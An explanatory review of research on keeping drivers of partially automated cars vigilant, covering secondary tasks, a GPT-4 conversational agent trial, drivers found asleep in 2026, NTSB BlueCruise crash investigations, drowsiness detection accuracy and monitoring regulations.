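If each question and answer takes five seconds, eight of them take up 1.5 per cent of a 45-minute drive. Even if the driver missed every hazard during those seconds, her overall miss rate would rise only from 2.0 to about 3.5 per cent, still below the 5.5 per cent of people who had no questions. If the car asked a question every minute, questions would take up about 8 per cent of the drive. She would then miss fewer hazards overall than people without questions only if she missed fewer than about 43 per cent of those that occurred during questions,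 assuming that the extra questions did not improve her watching any further. On these figures, rare questions probably help, but whether frequent ones do depends on how much a driver can see while answering.

### Why didn't the road questions help?

Mishler and Chen explain the difference with psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory. According to this theory, people have partly separate attentional resources for seeing and hearing, for spatial and verbal material, and for taking in information and responding to it. Two tasks interfere with each other more when they need the same resources. A driver can listen to a question about January while she watches the traffic, but she can't look for a speed-limit sign and study an approaching car at the same time.

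In the video, the road questions were all about things on the right-hand side of the road, and the hazards were in the opposite lane. Mishler and Chen suggest that the questions made people more engaged but also took their eyes off the hazards, and that these two effects cancelled out. They conclude that both disengagement and depletion contribute to the vigilance decrement.

I find this explanation plausible but weakly supported. Two effects that cancel would look the same as no effect, and the two groups' hit rates differed by no more than a hundredth of a percentage point. Looking right to answer a question can't have directly caused a miss, because no hazard appeared while a question was being asked. Any distraction must have lasted longer than the question, perhaps because people kept checking the signs in case the next question was about one. An eye tracker could have shown this, but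 the experiment recorded only key presses, spoken answers and questionnaires.

A better test would vary the topic and the need to look separately. Some drivers would get road questions they could answer from memory, such as what a flashing amber light means, and others would get general-knowledge questions about a picture on the dashboard. If looking is the problem, only the road questions should help.

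*How Simple Prompts Can Make Partially Automated Cars Safer* (Shipman, 2025) describes two Level 2 simulator experiments by Xiaolu Bai and Jing Feng in which questions about the road did help. In each experiment, 24 participants did six drives and had to take over the car at some point in every drive. On some drives the car beeped and displayed a question about the road, such as whether the vehicle behind was following at a safe distance. On others it displayed a question about an everyday matter, such as breakfast, or no question. The car notified the driver of the takeover on some drives but not on others.

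In the first experiment, participants could use their phones or do other things. They took over most promptly when answering road questions. According to Shipman, everyday questions also gave better results than no questions, although the paper's abstract mentions a benefit only from the road questions and the takeover notifications. Bai's own account, *Driving engagement in partially automated driving*, adds that the questions came about once a minute, and that road questions reduced crashes and time spent on other activities.

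The two teams' results may differ because their participants were looking in different places when the questions came. Mishler and Chen's participants had nothing to look at except the road, so a question about a sign could only move their eyes from one part of the scene to another. Bai and Feng's participants had phones, so a question about the vehicle behind could prompt someone reading a message to look up. If so, the effect of a question depends on whether it brings the eyes closer to the next hazard than they would otherwise have been. Neither team tested this idea, and their experiments also differed in other ways, including that one measured the detection of 68 hazards and the other measured takeovers.

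Mishler and Chen cite an air traffic control experiment that fits the same idea. Pop and colleagues (2012) had people click on each aircraft as it entered the airspace they were monitoring, and the vigilance decrement disappeared. Clicking occupied their eyes and hands, but it required them to look at the aircraft they were supposed to monitor.

### Manual drivers who talked

Researchers tested secondary tasks on tired drivers long before partial automation existed. In Drory's *Effects of rest and secondary task on simulated truck-driving task performance* (1985), 60 truck drivers from a mining company drove a simulator for seven hours. Some also did a short voice task, every 15 minutes according to Mishler and Chen. These drivers performed better than those without the task but reported more fatigue. Drivers given an extra half-hour's rest felt less tired but drove no better.

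Gershon and colleagues (2009) had ten people drive a monotonous simulated road for 140 minutes on two occasions, and on one of them introduced a trivia game after an hour. The game raised the drivers' arousal and improved their driving straight away, but the effect lasted only while the game was on.

In 2011, Atchley and Chan reported a similar benefit from a simple verbal task near the end of a dull drive of about 25 minutes. Drivers who did the task throughout gained nothing by the end. Atchley, Chan and Gregersen repeated the comparison over 90 minutes in *A strategically timed verbal task improves performance and neurophysiological alertness*. Their drivers heard a recorded word every four seconds and replied with whatever word came to mind, so they had almost nothing to remember. One group did this only for about the last ten minutes, another did it from the start, a third listened to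 a radio programme, and a fourth just drove.

| Group | Weaving in the last ninth of the drive (standard deviation of lane position) | Billboards recalled afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal task at the end only | 0.38 m | 64% |
| Verbal task from the start | 0.49 m | 34% |
| Radio programme | 0.46 m | Not significantly different from the others |
| No task | 0.55 m | 64% |

Drivers who started talking at the end weaved much less than they had just before, when their lane position varied by 0.51 metres. A brain-wave index of their alertness also improved. But each group had only ten people, because movement and faulty equipment had spoiled the recordings of 29 of the 69 participants.

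Steadier lane keeping is doubtful evidence of greater alertness. In the first part of the drive, the drivers who were already talking weaved less than those with no task (0.39 against 0.46 metres), but the brain-wave index did not differ between the groups. Talking may therefore steady the steering without making a driver more alert. Any such steadying effect is irrelevant to a supervising driver, because the car does the steering.

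The experiment supports good timing better than it supports brevity, though people often cite it as evidence that brief tasks help and continuous ones don't. After the first ninth of the drive, the drivers in the "continuous" group talked for only two minutes in each part, whereas those who benefited talked for about ten minutes without a break. The longest uninterrupted stretch of talking near the end produced the best lane keeping. The distinguishing factor was whether the task was new to the drivers when they were most tired.

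Billboard recall is more relevant to supervision because it shows what drivers noticed. Drivers who had the verbal task from the start recalled about half as many billboards as those who had no task, even though they talked for less than a third of the drive. Nobody had told them to remember the billboards, and forgetting an advertisement is not the same as missing a hazard. Still, the task seems to have made drivers somewhat less aware of what they passed, although it left their eyes free and put almost no load on their memory.

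### Awake, but watching what?

Under Level 3 the driver may do something more absorbing, and this seems to keep people awake. Miller and colleagues (2015) compared people who supervised the automation with people who read or watched videos. Mishler and Chen report that the readers and viewers were less likely to become drowsy, judging by yawns and eye closures. But the car gave them 20 seconds' notice before handing over control, in which time it would travel about 600 metres at 110 km/h. A Level 2 driver whose car has failed to detect a stopped lorry may have six seconds and no notice, so she could miss the lorry if she is watching a film, even if the film keeps her awake.

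In *It's Out of Our Hands Now!*, Jarosch, Kuhnt and colleagues compared a dull secondary task with an engaging one, also at Level 3. Fifty-six BMW employees did two simulated motorway rides. On one, they watched a letter change every 10 to 15 seconds on a tablet and touched the screen whenever it was a lower-case p. On the other, they answered quiz questions with four options each. After 25 minutes, the car prompted them to take over because of an accident ahead or a sensor failure in a bend.

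Self-rated sleepiness and PERCLOS rose during the letter task but not during the quiz. Takeovers did not differ significantly:

| Average takeover time | After the letter task | After the quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Accident ahead | 2.65 s | 3.14 s |
| Sensor failure | 2.47 s | 2.31 s |

These averages do not rule out a modest effect. If about 28 people faced each combination of task and emergency, the 95 per cent interval for the sensor failure runs from roughly 0.3 seconds quicker after the letter task to 0.6 seconds slower. The 0.16-second delay that Saxby's team found after automated driving is well within that range.

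The experiment had no condition in which drivers only watched the road. Both tasks kept their eyes on a tablet, so the result shows that a quiz is less tiring than waiting for a letter to appear, but not whether either task is better than supervising. The eye measures may also exaggerate the difference, because people tend to blink less while they read. The sleepiness ratings don't have that problem, and they also showed less sleepiness with the quiz.

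### Talking to the car

Conversation leaves the driver's eyes free, and language models now let a car converse. In earlier experiments, a hidden person or recorded messages played the assistant. *Driven to discussion*, by Large, Burnett and colleagues, tested conversation as a remedy for passive fatigue. Twenty people followed another car in a simulator for two half-hour drives in the early afternoon, when people are naturally less alert.

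*Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a later experiment in which a voice assistant spoke every three minutes during a 30-minute simulated Level 3 drive. With the assistant, drivers were less sleepy, had no microsleeps and were 39 per cent more likely to take over successfully than without it. However, some of the messages were hazard alerts, so drivers may have taken over better because the assistant told them about the road rather than because talking kept them alert.

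*Small Talk, Big Impact?* tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a real Level 3 prototype on a closed track in Australia. Forty people rode in it at up to 50 km/h with a safety driver beside them. For the first half-hour, they watched short documentaries and took over the driving three times. Then they did seven identical three-minute laps with nothing to do. On the sixth lap, the agent talked to 25 of them for two minutes, mostly about what they could see around them. The other 15 had no conversation.

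Drivers rated their sleepiness on the KSS before the drive, at the start of the fifth lap and at the start of the seventh. The groups differed only at the last rating, when those who had talked to the agent felt more alert (p = 0.028). On video, they fidgeted less and looked around more during and after the conversation, although some still yawned and blinked slowly.

The last rating came about a minute after the conversation ended, so it doesn't show whether the effect would have lasted another lap. The agent's typical greeting also asked whether the driver felt alert and engaged, which may have influenced the rating. Most importantly, the team did not measure hazard detection. They included a final takeover to give participants a realistic setting for the interviews, but left it out of the analysis.

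That omission matters because drivers' feelings and performance often don't match in this research. Drory's truck drivers drove better with a voice task but felt more tired. Atchley's drivers weaved less once they began to talk, yet their engagement scores fell over the drive as much as the other drivers' did. Drivers in Mishler and Chen's general-knowledge group detected more hazards but did not rate themselves significantly less stressed. A driver who feels wide awake after a conversation may therefore not be watching the road any better.

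Several participants in the track experiment said the agent might be distracting. One said that being asked what was around might make people take their eyes off the road. Such complaints were more common among drivers who had not become sleepier during the laps, as underload theories would predict, since those drivers had little to gain from the agent. The team suggests using a driver monitoring system to choose when the agent speaks.

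Some drivers would accept a couple of minutes of conversation with the agent every 20 minutes for safety, while others asked for music, word games or company. The team notes that people may switch off an agent that bores them. But a richer conversation would be closer to a phone call, and the evidence on phone calls is not encouraging.

### How a task takes attention away

Mishler and Chen cite a meta-analysis by Caird and colleagues (2018), which found that manual drivers who use a phone detect fewer hazards and have more collisions. Atchley and colleagues cite crash studies in which talking on a phone, even hands-free, was associated with about four times the usual risk. The higher risk with hands-free calls suggests that calls harm drivers by more than occupying their eyes and hands.

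Memory load is one likely reason a secondary task can impair vigilance. Helton and Russell had people watch for a letter O among Ds and reversed Ds while also remembering words or positions. Detection declined more steeply when they had more to remember. Remembering words interfered with watching, even though a verbal task should conflict little with a visual one under multiple resource theory. A spoken task can therefore still do harm. The questions in Mishler and Chen's experiment required hardly any memory, because the driver could answer and forget them.

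The driver's interest in the task matters too. In Bai and Feng's second experiment, 24 other people did the same six drives but could earn money by solving anagrams on their phones. They took over worse in all conditions, and neither kind of question made much difference. This weakens the case for using prompts as a safeguard, because they helped mildly occupied drivers but did little for the absorbed drivers who needed them most.

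An anagram has nearly every feature that could distract a driver: it occupies the eyes and memory, has no natural stopping point, and in this case earned the driver money. The experiment can't show which of these features impaired the drivers. The two experiments also had different participants, though their performance differed in the expected direction.

In *Examining Driver Attention in Automated Vehicles*, Proskurin and Greenlee (2025) proposed an experiment on a more ordinary interruption, push notifications on the car's console. People would look for road hazards at Level 2 with and without the notifications. Unlike the experiment with the conversational agent, this design measures hazard detection. The researchers expected notifications to reduce vigilance and slow reactions, but this was only a hypothesis. Notifications are brief, like Mishler and Chen's questions, but they draw the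 eyes to a screen, so comparing the two could help show whether a task's brevity matters more than where the driver has to look.

### What separates a helpful task from a harmful one?

Mishler and Chen contrast brief, occasional tasks with continuous ones that burden memory, but the experiments behind this contrast differ in many other respects. Few researchers have changed one feature of a task and kept the rest the same, and fewer still have done so at Level 2.

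| Feature | Probably helps | Probably harms | Tested or inferred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the driver has to look | Nowhere in particular, or back at the traffic from a phone | Away from the traffic | Tested at Level 2, with conflicting results for road questions |
| Spoken or displayed | Spoken | Displayed | Inferred; displayed questions also helped in Bai and Feng's first experiment |
| Brief or continuous | Brief | Continuous | Inferred for Level 2; tested in manual driving, but mixed up with timing |
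| Timing | Starts once the driver is tired | Runs from the beginning | Tested in manual driving, inferred for Level 2 |
| Memory | The driver can answer and forget | The driver has to hold something in mind | Tested in laboratory monitoring, inferred for Level 2 |
| Reward | None | Money or strong interest | Tested at Level 2, but only by comparing two experiments |
| Who sets the pace | Unclear | Unclear | Inferred |

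Pace is the hardest of these factors to judge. In the Level 2 experiments, the car set the pace of the questions that helped, while drivers worked through the harmful anagrams at their own pace. But the two kinds of task differed in almost every other way, so pace may have had no effect on the results.

A secondary task may distract drivers less if they can set its pace. Atchley and colleagues cite an experiment by Kunar and colleagues (2008) in which a word game slowed people's responses in a tracking task more than a conversation did. They suggest that people can pause a conversation when something else needs their attention, whereas in a game they have to keep answering. A supervising driver who sees brake lights ahead can stop talking.

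Drivers left to themselves, however, don't necessarily fit their activities around the traffic. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Gershon, Haus and colleagues (2025) observed 14 people during their first month with Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The drivers learned how the car's attention reminders worked and did other things in the gaps between them, though a gap doesn't mean the road ahead is clear.

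A car could hold back a question while another vehicle is merging, for example, but it can only do this for hazards it has detected. If its sensors miss a stopped lorry, it might ask a question as the car approaches the lorry. The driver would then have to notice the lorry and ignore the question, which is easier if the question is short, doesn't require looking away from the road and can go unanswered.

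## Do drivers fall asleep in partially automated cars on the road, and can the car prevent it?

Some drivers do fall asleep on public roads while a Level 2 system is driving. In 2026, police in Canada and China caught people asleep in moving cars with the automation apparently on, and bystanders filmed others. These cases don't show how often it happens, or whether it happens more than in manual driving. Cars can detect some drowsy drivers, but one of the oldest methods stops working when the car steers. In two fatal American crashes, the car's monitoring camera was not designed to detect drowsiness.

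### Asleep at motorway speed

One night in November 2026, Chinese police saw on camera a car on the Shanghai–Kunming expressway whose driver and front passenger were asleep. The driver's hands were off the wheel and the assistance system appeared to be on, according to Global Times' *Police wake up sleeping driver as car travels with assistance system engaged* (2026). Officers traced the number plate, woke him with a phone call and guided him to a service area. He had switched on the assistance because he was exhausted from a long drive, and he had no clear memory of what happened next.

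In the same month, police in Ottawa stopped a Tesla driver whose eyes were closed and whose hands were off the wheel (Fadilpasic, 2026, *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel*). The driver had to pay 490 Canadian dollars. *Dashcam* (Viviani, 2026) describes a California crash in which a Tesla hit a police car and two people were injured. The Tesla driver claimed to have been asleep with the self-driving system on. This claim alone is weak evidence, because a driver may prefer it to another explanation.

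NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, the largest collection of such cases. Seventeen of the videos appeared in 2026. In September, Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi cited them in a letter to the US transportation secretary, asking what the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, knew about drowsiness in crashes involving Tesla's two Level 2 systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Monitoring evidently failed to keep some of these drivers awake. But a video seldom proves which system was on. Carscoops, a car news site, could not tell which was on in a video of a driver apparently nodding off in a Tesla Model X.

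The letter also criticises a message that Tesla reportedly began showing drivers in 2025. Raja Krishnamoorthi's office, in *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), gives the wording as "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". Krishnamoorthi objects that the message recommends a system that needs constant supervision just after the car has detected that the driver is less able to supervise it.

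The experiments on sleep loss support this objection, since tired people were much more likely to fall asleep with automation than when steering. But as Ahlström pointed out, a car that keeps its lane may prevent some crashes when the driver is sleepy. Nobody seems to have compared the crash risk of supervising while drowsy with that of steering while drowsy on real roads. Stopping to sleep is safer than either, but the message as quoted doesn't suggest it.

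### Why 43 videos don't give a rate

A sleeping driver is much easier to film in an automated car. Suppose people fall asleep equally often in manual and automated driving, but a manual driver wakes or leaves the lane within five seconds, while an automated car keeps driving for five minutes. Passing motorists would then have at least 60 times as long to notice and film the driver in the automated car, so nearly all the videos would show automated cars even though automation did not make drivers fall asleep more often.

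Crash records may have the opposite bias. A driver who falls asleep while steering manually can drift off the road and be recorded, but partial automation may keep a sleeping driver's car in its lane for five minutes, and crash records miss that episode unless the car hits something.

To find out whether automation makes falling asleep more common, researchers need

rate ratio = (sleep episodes with automation ÷ hours with automation) ÷ (sleep episodes in manual driving ÷ hours of manual driving)

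The videos supply part of the first number and none of the other three. Even with all four, the comparison would be unfair if people use automation mainly on long, dull motorway trips or, like the driver in China, when they are already tired. The hours in each mode would have to match in road type, time of day and recent sleep, ideally for the same drivers.

American authorities have not collected the hours or miles driven with partial automation on. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates transport accidents, had recommended that NHTSA require manufacturers to report crashes and the miles driven with these systems on. In letters to the transportation department, NHTSA and Ford, the NTSB (2026) closed that recommendation as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded". The replacement recommendations cover crash notifications and better data recorders,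 but not mileage.

Manufacturers' own comparisons of crash rates per mile don't measure how many drivers were asleep. A Reuters investigation also found weak and misleading analysis behind Tesla's claim that Full Self-Driving is far safer than human driving, according to a June 2026 letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026).

Naturalistic studies, which record people's ordinary driving for weeks, could count both the episodes of sleep and the hours driven. The closest example is Cooper's six- to eight-week study, in which drivers showed no more visible fatigue with partial automation than without it, but it was too small to show whether they fell asleep more often. Thirty people driving 40 minutes a day cover about 1,000 hours in seven weeks. If manual drivers fell asleep once in every 10,000 hours, a study would need about 250,000 hours in each mode for an 80 per cent chance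 of detecting a doubling with automation. Those hours should produce about 25 episodes in manual driving and, if the rate did double, 50 with automation.

### Two BlueCruise crashes

Crash investigators can examine a driver's state more closely than a video can. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the investigation of two nighttime crashes in early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles. The crashes killed three people in total. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

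The crashes closely resemble the stopped-lorry example in earlier sections. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control by design does not respond to stationary vehicles that its sensors have not detected moving, because signs and bridges could otherwise cause sudden braking. Both cars were travelling at more than 70 mph. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current automatic emergency braking to respond in such conditions either, so the driver's attention was the only dependable protection.

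The San Antonio crash happened in the 26th minute of the trip. During the last five seconds before it, the driver looked mainly at the central screen, which was showing directions to a charging station. He looked at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds in total, while the car covered about 167 metres. The car had warned him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash to look at the road. Yet for the final five seconds, its monitoring system rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

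An image from two seconds before the impact shows the driver's head at or near the headrest, his left eye apparently closed and his right eye partly open. This could suggest sleepiness, but one image isn't enough to tell a long eyelid closure from a blink or a downward look, and his gaze was moving between the screen and the road. The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction that stemmed from relying too much on the automation. Ford's equipment saved only five seconds of detailed gaze data from before the crash, far too little for a useful PERCLOS measurement.

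The Philadelphia crash happened at 3:16 in the morning, when the body clock does little to keep people awake. The NTSB listed the probable cause as alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. The driver was also going 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. Alcohol causes sleepiness as well as slowing reactions, so even if investigators knew how sleepy she was, they could not tell what supervising the automation contributed.

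Neither probable cause includes drowsiness. According to Raja Krishnamoorthi's office, NHTSA's current engineering analysis of Full Self-Driving concerns whether the system recognises poor visibility, which is a different problem from driver inattention or drowsiness. The best-documented American crashes therefore support the concern that supervising drivers stop watching the road, but provide little evidence about whether they fall asleep.

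Shortly before each crash, another driver had swerved round the same stationary vehicles. In San Antonio, that driver was controlling her speed herself because her car had no cruise control. In Philadelphia, that driver avoided the stopped cars but then lost control and hit the barriers. These cases are weak evidence for a comparison with manual driving, because they involve only two people and investigators looked for them because a crash followed.

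Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Crash counts are evidently incomplete too, regardless of whether they record driver drowsiness.

### What the car can see of its driver

Many cars try to detect drowsiness by comparing the driver's steering corrections with earlier ones. At Level 2 this method fails, as lane position does, because the car does the steering. Ford's version, Driver Alert System, works only when the driver steers.

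Level 2 cars can instead check for hands on the wheel, usually with a sensor that measures small twisting forces. In its hands-on mode, BlueCruise gives its first warning after 15 seconds without such a force. But the force only shows that someone is touching the wheel, so the car can fail to warn a sleeping driver whose hand is resting there and can warn an alert driver who is holding the wheel too lightly.

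Cameras come closer to measuring wakefulness, but what they can detect depends on the software. Some software estimates where the driver's eyes and head are pointing, and some measures how far and how long the eyelids close. The BlueCruise camera in both crash cars estimated eye and head direction. Ford designed it to detect distraction, not drowsiness or impairment, and defined distraction as looking away from the road for more than five seconds. A 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count.

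A gaze monitor checks whether a driver is looking at the road, so it does not detect drowsiness if she stares ahead with heavy eyelids. It may respond once her eyes close completely and it can no longer detect her gaze on the road, but by then she is asleep. To warn her earlier, the car has to detect slower blinks and longer partial eye closures over several minutes.

In *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue*, Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues (2026) cite an on-road study in which longer eyelid closures and related measures detected impaired driving in severely sleep-deprived drivers. They also warn that glare, reflections and sudden changes in light, such as at a tunnel entrance, make cameras less accurate.

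Drowsiness thresholds set on manual drivers may not suit supervising drivers. In Scanlon's simulator experiment, PERCLOS was about two and a half times as high during monitoring as during steering, even in the first ten minutes. A car using a manual-driving threshold would give false warnings if people simply let their eyelids droop more when they don't have to steer, but correct ones if they are less alert from the start. A developer can find out which is true only by testing the detector at Level 2 against an independent measure of sleepiness.

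### How accurate is detection at Level 2?

In *Detecting Driver Sleepiness Using Consumer Wearable Devices*, Lu, Karlsson and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of sleepiness in drivers' heartbeats rather than their eyelids. Forty-three people wore chest-band heart monitors while driving on real roads. Each drove manually and with partial automation, both after normal sleep and when short of sleep, and rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) every five minutes. When they were severely sleepy, their hearts beat more slowly and the time between beats varied more. Automation had little effect on this relationship.

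The team trained a program to distinguish sleepy periods from alert ones. They evaluated it by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen sleepy period higher than a randomly chosen alert one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The program's AUC was 0.76 with heart data alone and 0.88 when it was also given how long the person had been driving and whether it was day or night.

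These figures cover manual and automated driving together, so they don't give the accuracy at Level 2. They also sound better than they would feel in a car. If the scores for sleepy and alert periods follow bell curves of equal width, then

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

which gives a d′ of 1.0 for heart data alone and 1.7 with the additional information. From this one can estimate what happens when the manufacturer makes the alarm more or less sensitive:

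| Setting of the alarm | Heart data alone | With driving time and day or night |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of sleepy periods | False alarm in 44% of alert periods | False alarm in 21% of alert periods |
| False alarm in 1% of alert periods | Catches 9% of sleepy periods | Catches 25% of sleepy periods |

If the system checked for sleepiness every five minutes, the more sensitive setting would give an alert driver two or three false warnings an hour, even with the additional information. She would soon ignore the warnings or switch them off. The stricter setting would give her a false warning only about once every eight hours, but it would miss three quarters of the sleepy periods.

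The car has several chances to detect a driver who stays sleepy. If its judgements were independent, a detector that caught 25 per cent of sleepy periods would catch 82 per cent of sleepy drivers within half an hour, though that is a long time to be sleepy at motorway speed. In practice the errors will tend to repeat, because a driver whose heart shows little change in one period will probably show little in the next.

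The improvement from 0.76 to 0.88 also needs careful interpretation, because the time of day indicates the risk of sleepiness rather than the driver's actual state. If the sleep-deprived drives took place mostly at night, as in the Swedish motorway experiment, the program could do well by treating every night driver as sleepy. It would then wrongly warn a nurse who had slept all day before a night shift and fail to warn a tired new parent driving at noon.

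Bosch and colleagues found further support for heart measures in professional train drivers, 14 in a simulator and six on a real train. The drivers did a tiring memory task in which they compared each item they heard with an earlier one. After an hour, heart-rate variability and breathing had changed as expected in both settings, while blink duration and brain waves showed no clear pattern. Because the task was demanding, it probably causes active fatigue, so the results may not apply to drivers who are tired from having too little to do.

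### After the alarm

A car usually gives increasingly strong warnings once it classifies the driver as inattentive. BlueCruise starts with a message in the instrument panel, with or without a chime, then adds a continuous sound and a vibration. If the driver still doesn't look at the road, the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane markings.

Warnings work better for distraction than for drowsiness. A distracted driver can look up and be fully capable within seconds, but an alarm doesn't reduce a sleepy driver's need for sleep, so it may have to wake her again a few minutes later. A useful drowsiness warning therefore has to get her to stop somewhere safe while she is still alert enough to drive there.

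Slowing down is much better than continuing at full speed with nobody watching, but a car stopped or moving slowly in a motorway lane is the kind of obstacle that both Mach-Es hit. Moving to the hard shoulder first would reduce the risk of a collision, if the car can change lanes reliably without help.

Some manufacturers also use a lockout, which prevents the driver from switching the automation back on for the rest of the trip or longer. This can deter people from choosing to look at their phones. A lockout is harder to justify for a drowsy driver while the car is moving, because it returns the steering to someone who has just been assessed as unfit to supervise. It makes more sense after the car has stopped.

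### What the rules test

European rules treat drowsiness and looking away as separate problems. Under the EU's General Safety Regulation, all new cars since July 2024 must have a drowsiness and attention warning. Detailed requirements adopted in 2021 call for a warning by level 8 on the KSS, when a person is sleepy and needs some effort to stay awake. In the NASA experiments, participants averaged between 5.9 and 6.9 after monitoring automation, so the rule would not have required a warning for the average participant, despite frequent slow eye movements.

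The regulation defines this warning as one that assesses the driver's alertness by analysing the vehicle's systems, and it doesn't require a camera. A manufacturer can therefore base the warning on the driver's steering, which doesn't help when the car is steering itself. Since July 2026, the EU has also required all new cars to have a distraction warning for drivers who look away from the road for too long.

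UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, requires cars with Level 2 systems to check that drivers remain engaged, mainly by monitoring their hands and gaze, and to escalate warnings if they do not. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for consumers, goes further: its driver-monitoring assessment gives credit for detecting drowsiness, microsleeps and sleep as well as distraction. The assessment is voluntary, so a manufacturer can legally sell a car that scores badly.

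| Rule, test or recommendation | Covers looking away? | Covers drowsiness? |
|---|---|---|
| EU drowsiness and attention warning | Not its main purpose | Yes, by KSS 8 |
| EU distraction warning | Yes | No |
| UN Regulation 171 | Yes, and hands | Sets no KSS level for a warning |
| Euro NCAP 2026 | Yes | Yes, including microsleeps and sleep |
| NTSB recommendations, 2026 | Yes, including repeated short glances | No |

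The United States has no federal performance standard for driver monitoring, and the NTSB says one is urgently needed. The agency's recommendations focus on repeated short glances away, phones held in the line of sight and, separately, alcohol, so a manufacturer could fully follow the one on driver monitoring and still sell a car that doesn't detect drooping eyelids.

European approval doesn't show how well a particular system works either. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that Europe has approved Full Self-Driving based on a safety file that Tesla asked to keep sealed. If the file contains figures on how often the monitoring misses a drowsy driver, outside researchers can't check them.

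### A seat that moves

A car could try to delay drowsiness instead of waiting for it. *Effects of a Motion Seat System on Driver's Passive Task-Related Fatigue* describes a test of a seat that slowly stretched and bent the driver's body by changing the angle of its back and cushion and the pressure on the lower back at one-minute intervals. Twenty people who had slept for more than eight hours drove on a quiet Korean motorway for 90 minutes on each of two afternoons. The seat stayed still throughout one drive and moved only in the second half of the other.

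| Change during the drive | Seat still throughout | Seat moving in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| PERCLOS, first to second half | Rose from 0.49% to 0.76% | No significant change |
| Variation in speed, first to second half | Rose by 11.7% | Rose by 7.3% |
| Self-rated drowsiness, before to after | Rose by 1.40 standard deviations | Rose by 0.73 standard deviations |

The ratings favour the moving seat, but drivers could feel whether it was moving and may have guessed what the researchers hoped for. This is less of a problem for the eyelid data, but eye closure was very low in both halves. The researchers also tested the change separately for each seat condition, and a significant rise in only one doesn't establish that the two changes differed. They left out one driver who became severely drowsy, although such drivers most need a remedy.

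The main limitation is that the researchers switched off adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, so everyone drove manually. The seat might help supervising drivers more, because they lack the stimulation of steering, or it might make them more comfortable without making them watch the road. Nobody measured whether the drivers noticed hazards. The same paper cites an experiment in which cool air on the face lowered sleepiness by 0.5 to 0.6 points on the KSS, about half the difference between monitoring and steering in the NASA studies.

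### What train drivers learned to do

Railways have tried for much longer to check that a train driver with little to do is still awake. A dead-man pedal stops the train if the driver releases it. Other devices require the driver to press a button or pedal at intervals. Bosch and colleagues report that drivers can learn to respond to these devices so automatically that they keep doing it even when their vigilance and grasp of the situation have declined.

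The pedal is still useful because it stops the train if the driver collapses. It fails as a test of alertness because the correct response is always the same and has nothing to do with the track ahead. A reminder to touch the steering wheel has the same two weaknesses. Gershon and Haus's study of new Autopilot users found that drivers also learn the timing of these reminders, and a practised hand movement is weak evidence that they have seen the traffic.

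A harder check would vary its timing and require the driver to notice something on the road, which would make it a secondary task, with the benefits and risks of one. Measuring eyelids or heartbeats requires no response that could become a habit, but it detects sleepiness more readily than the kind of inattention investigators found in San Antonio, where the driver was wide awake.
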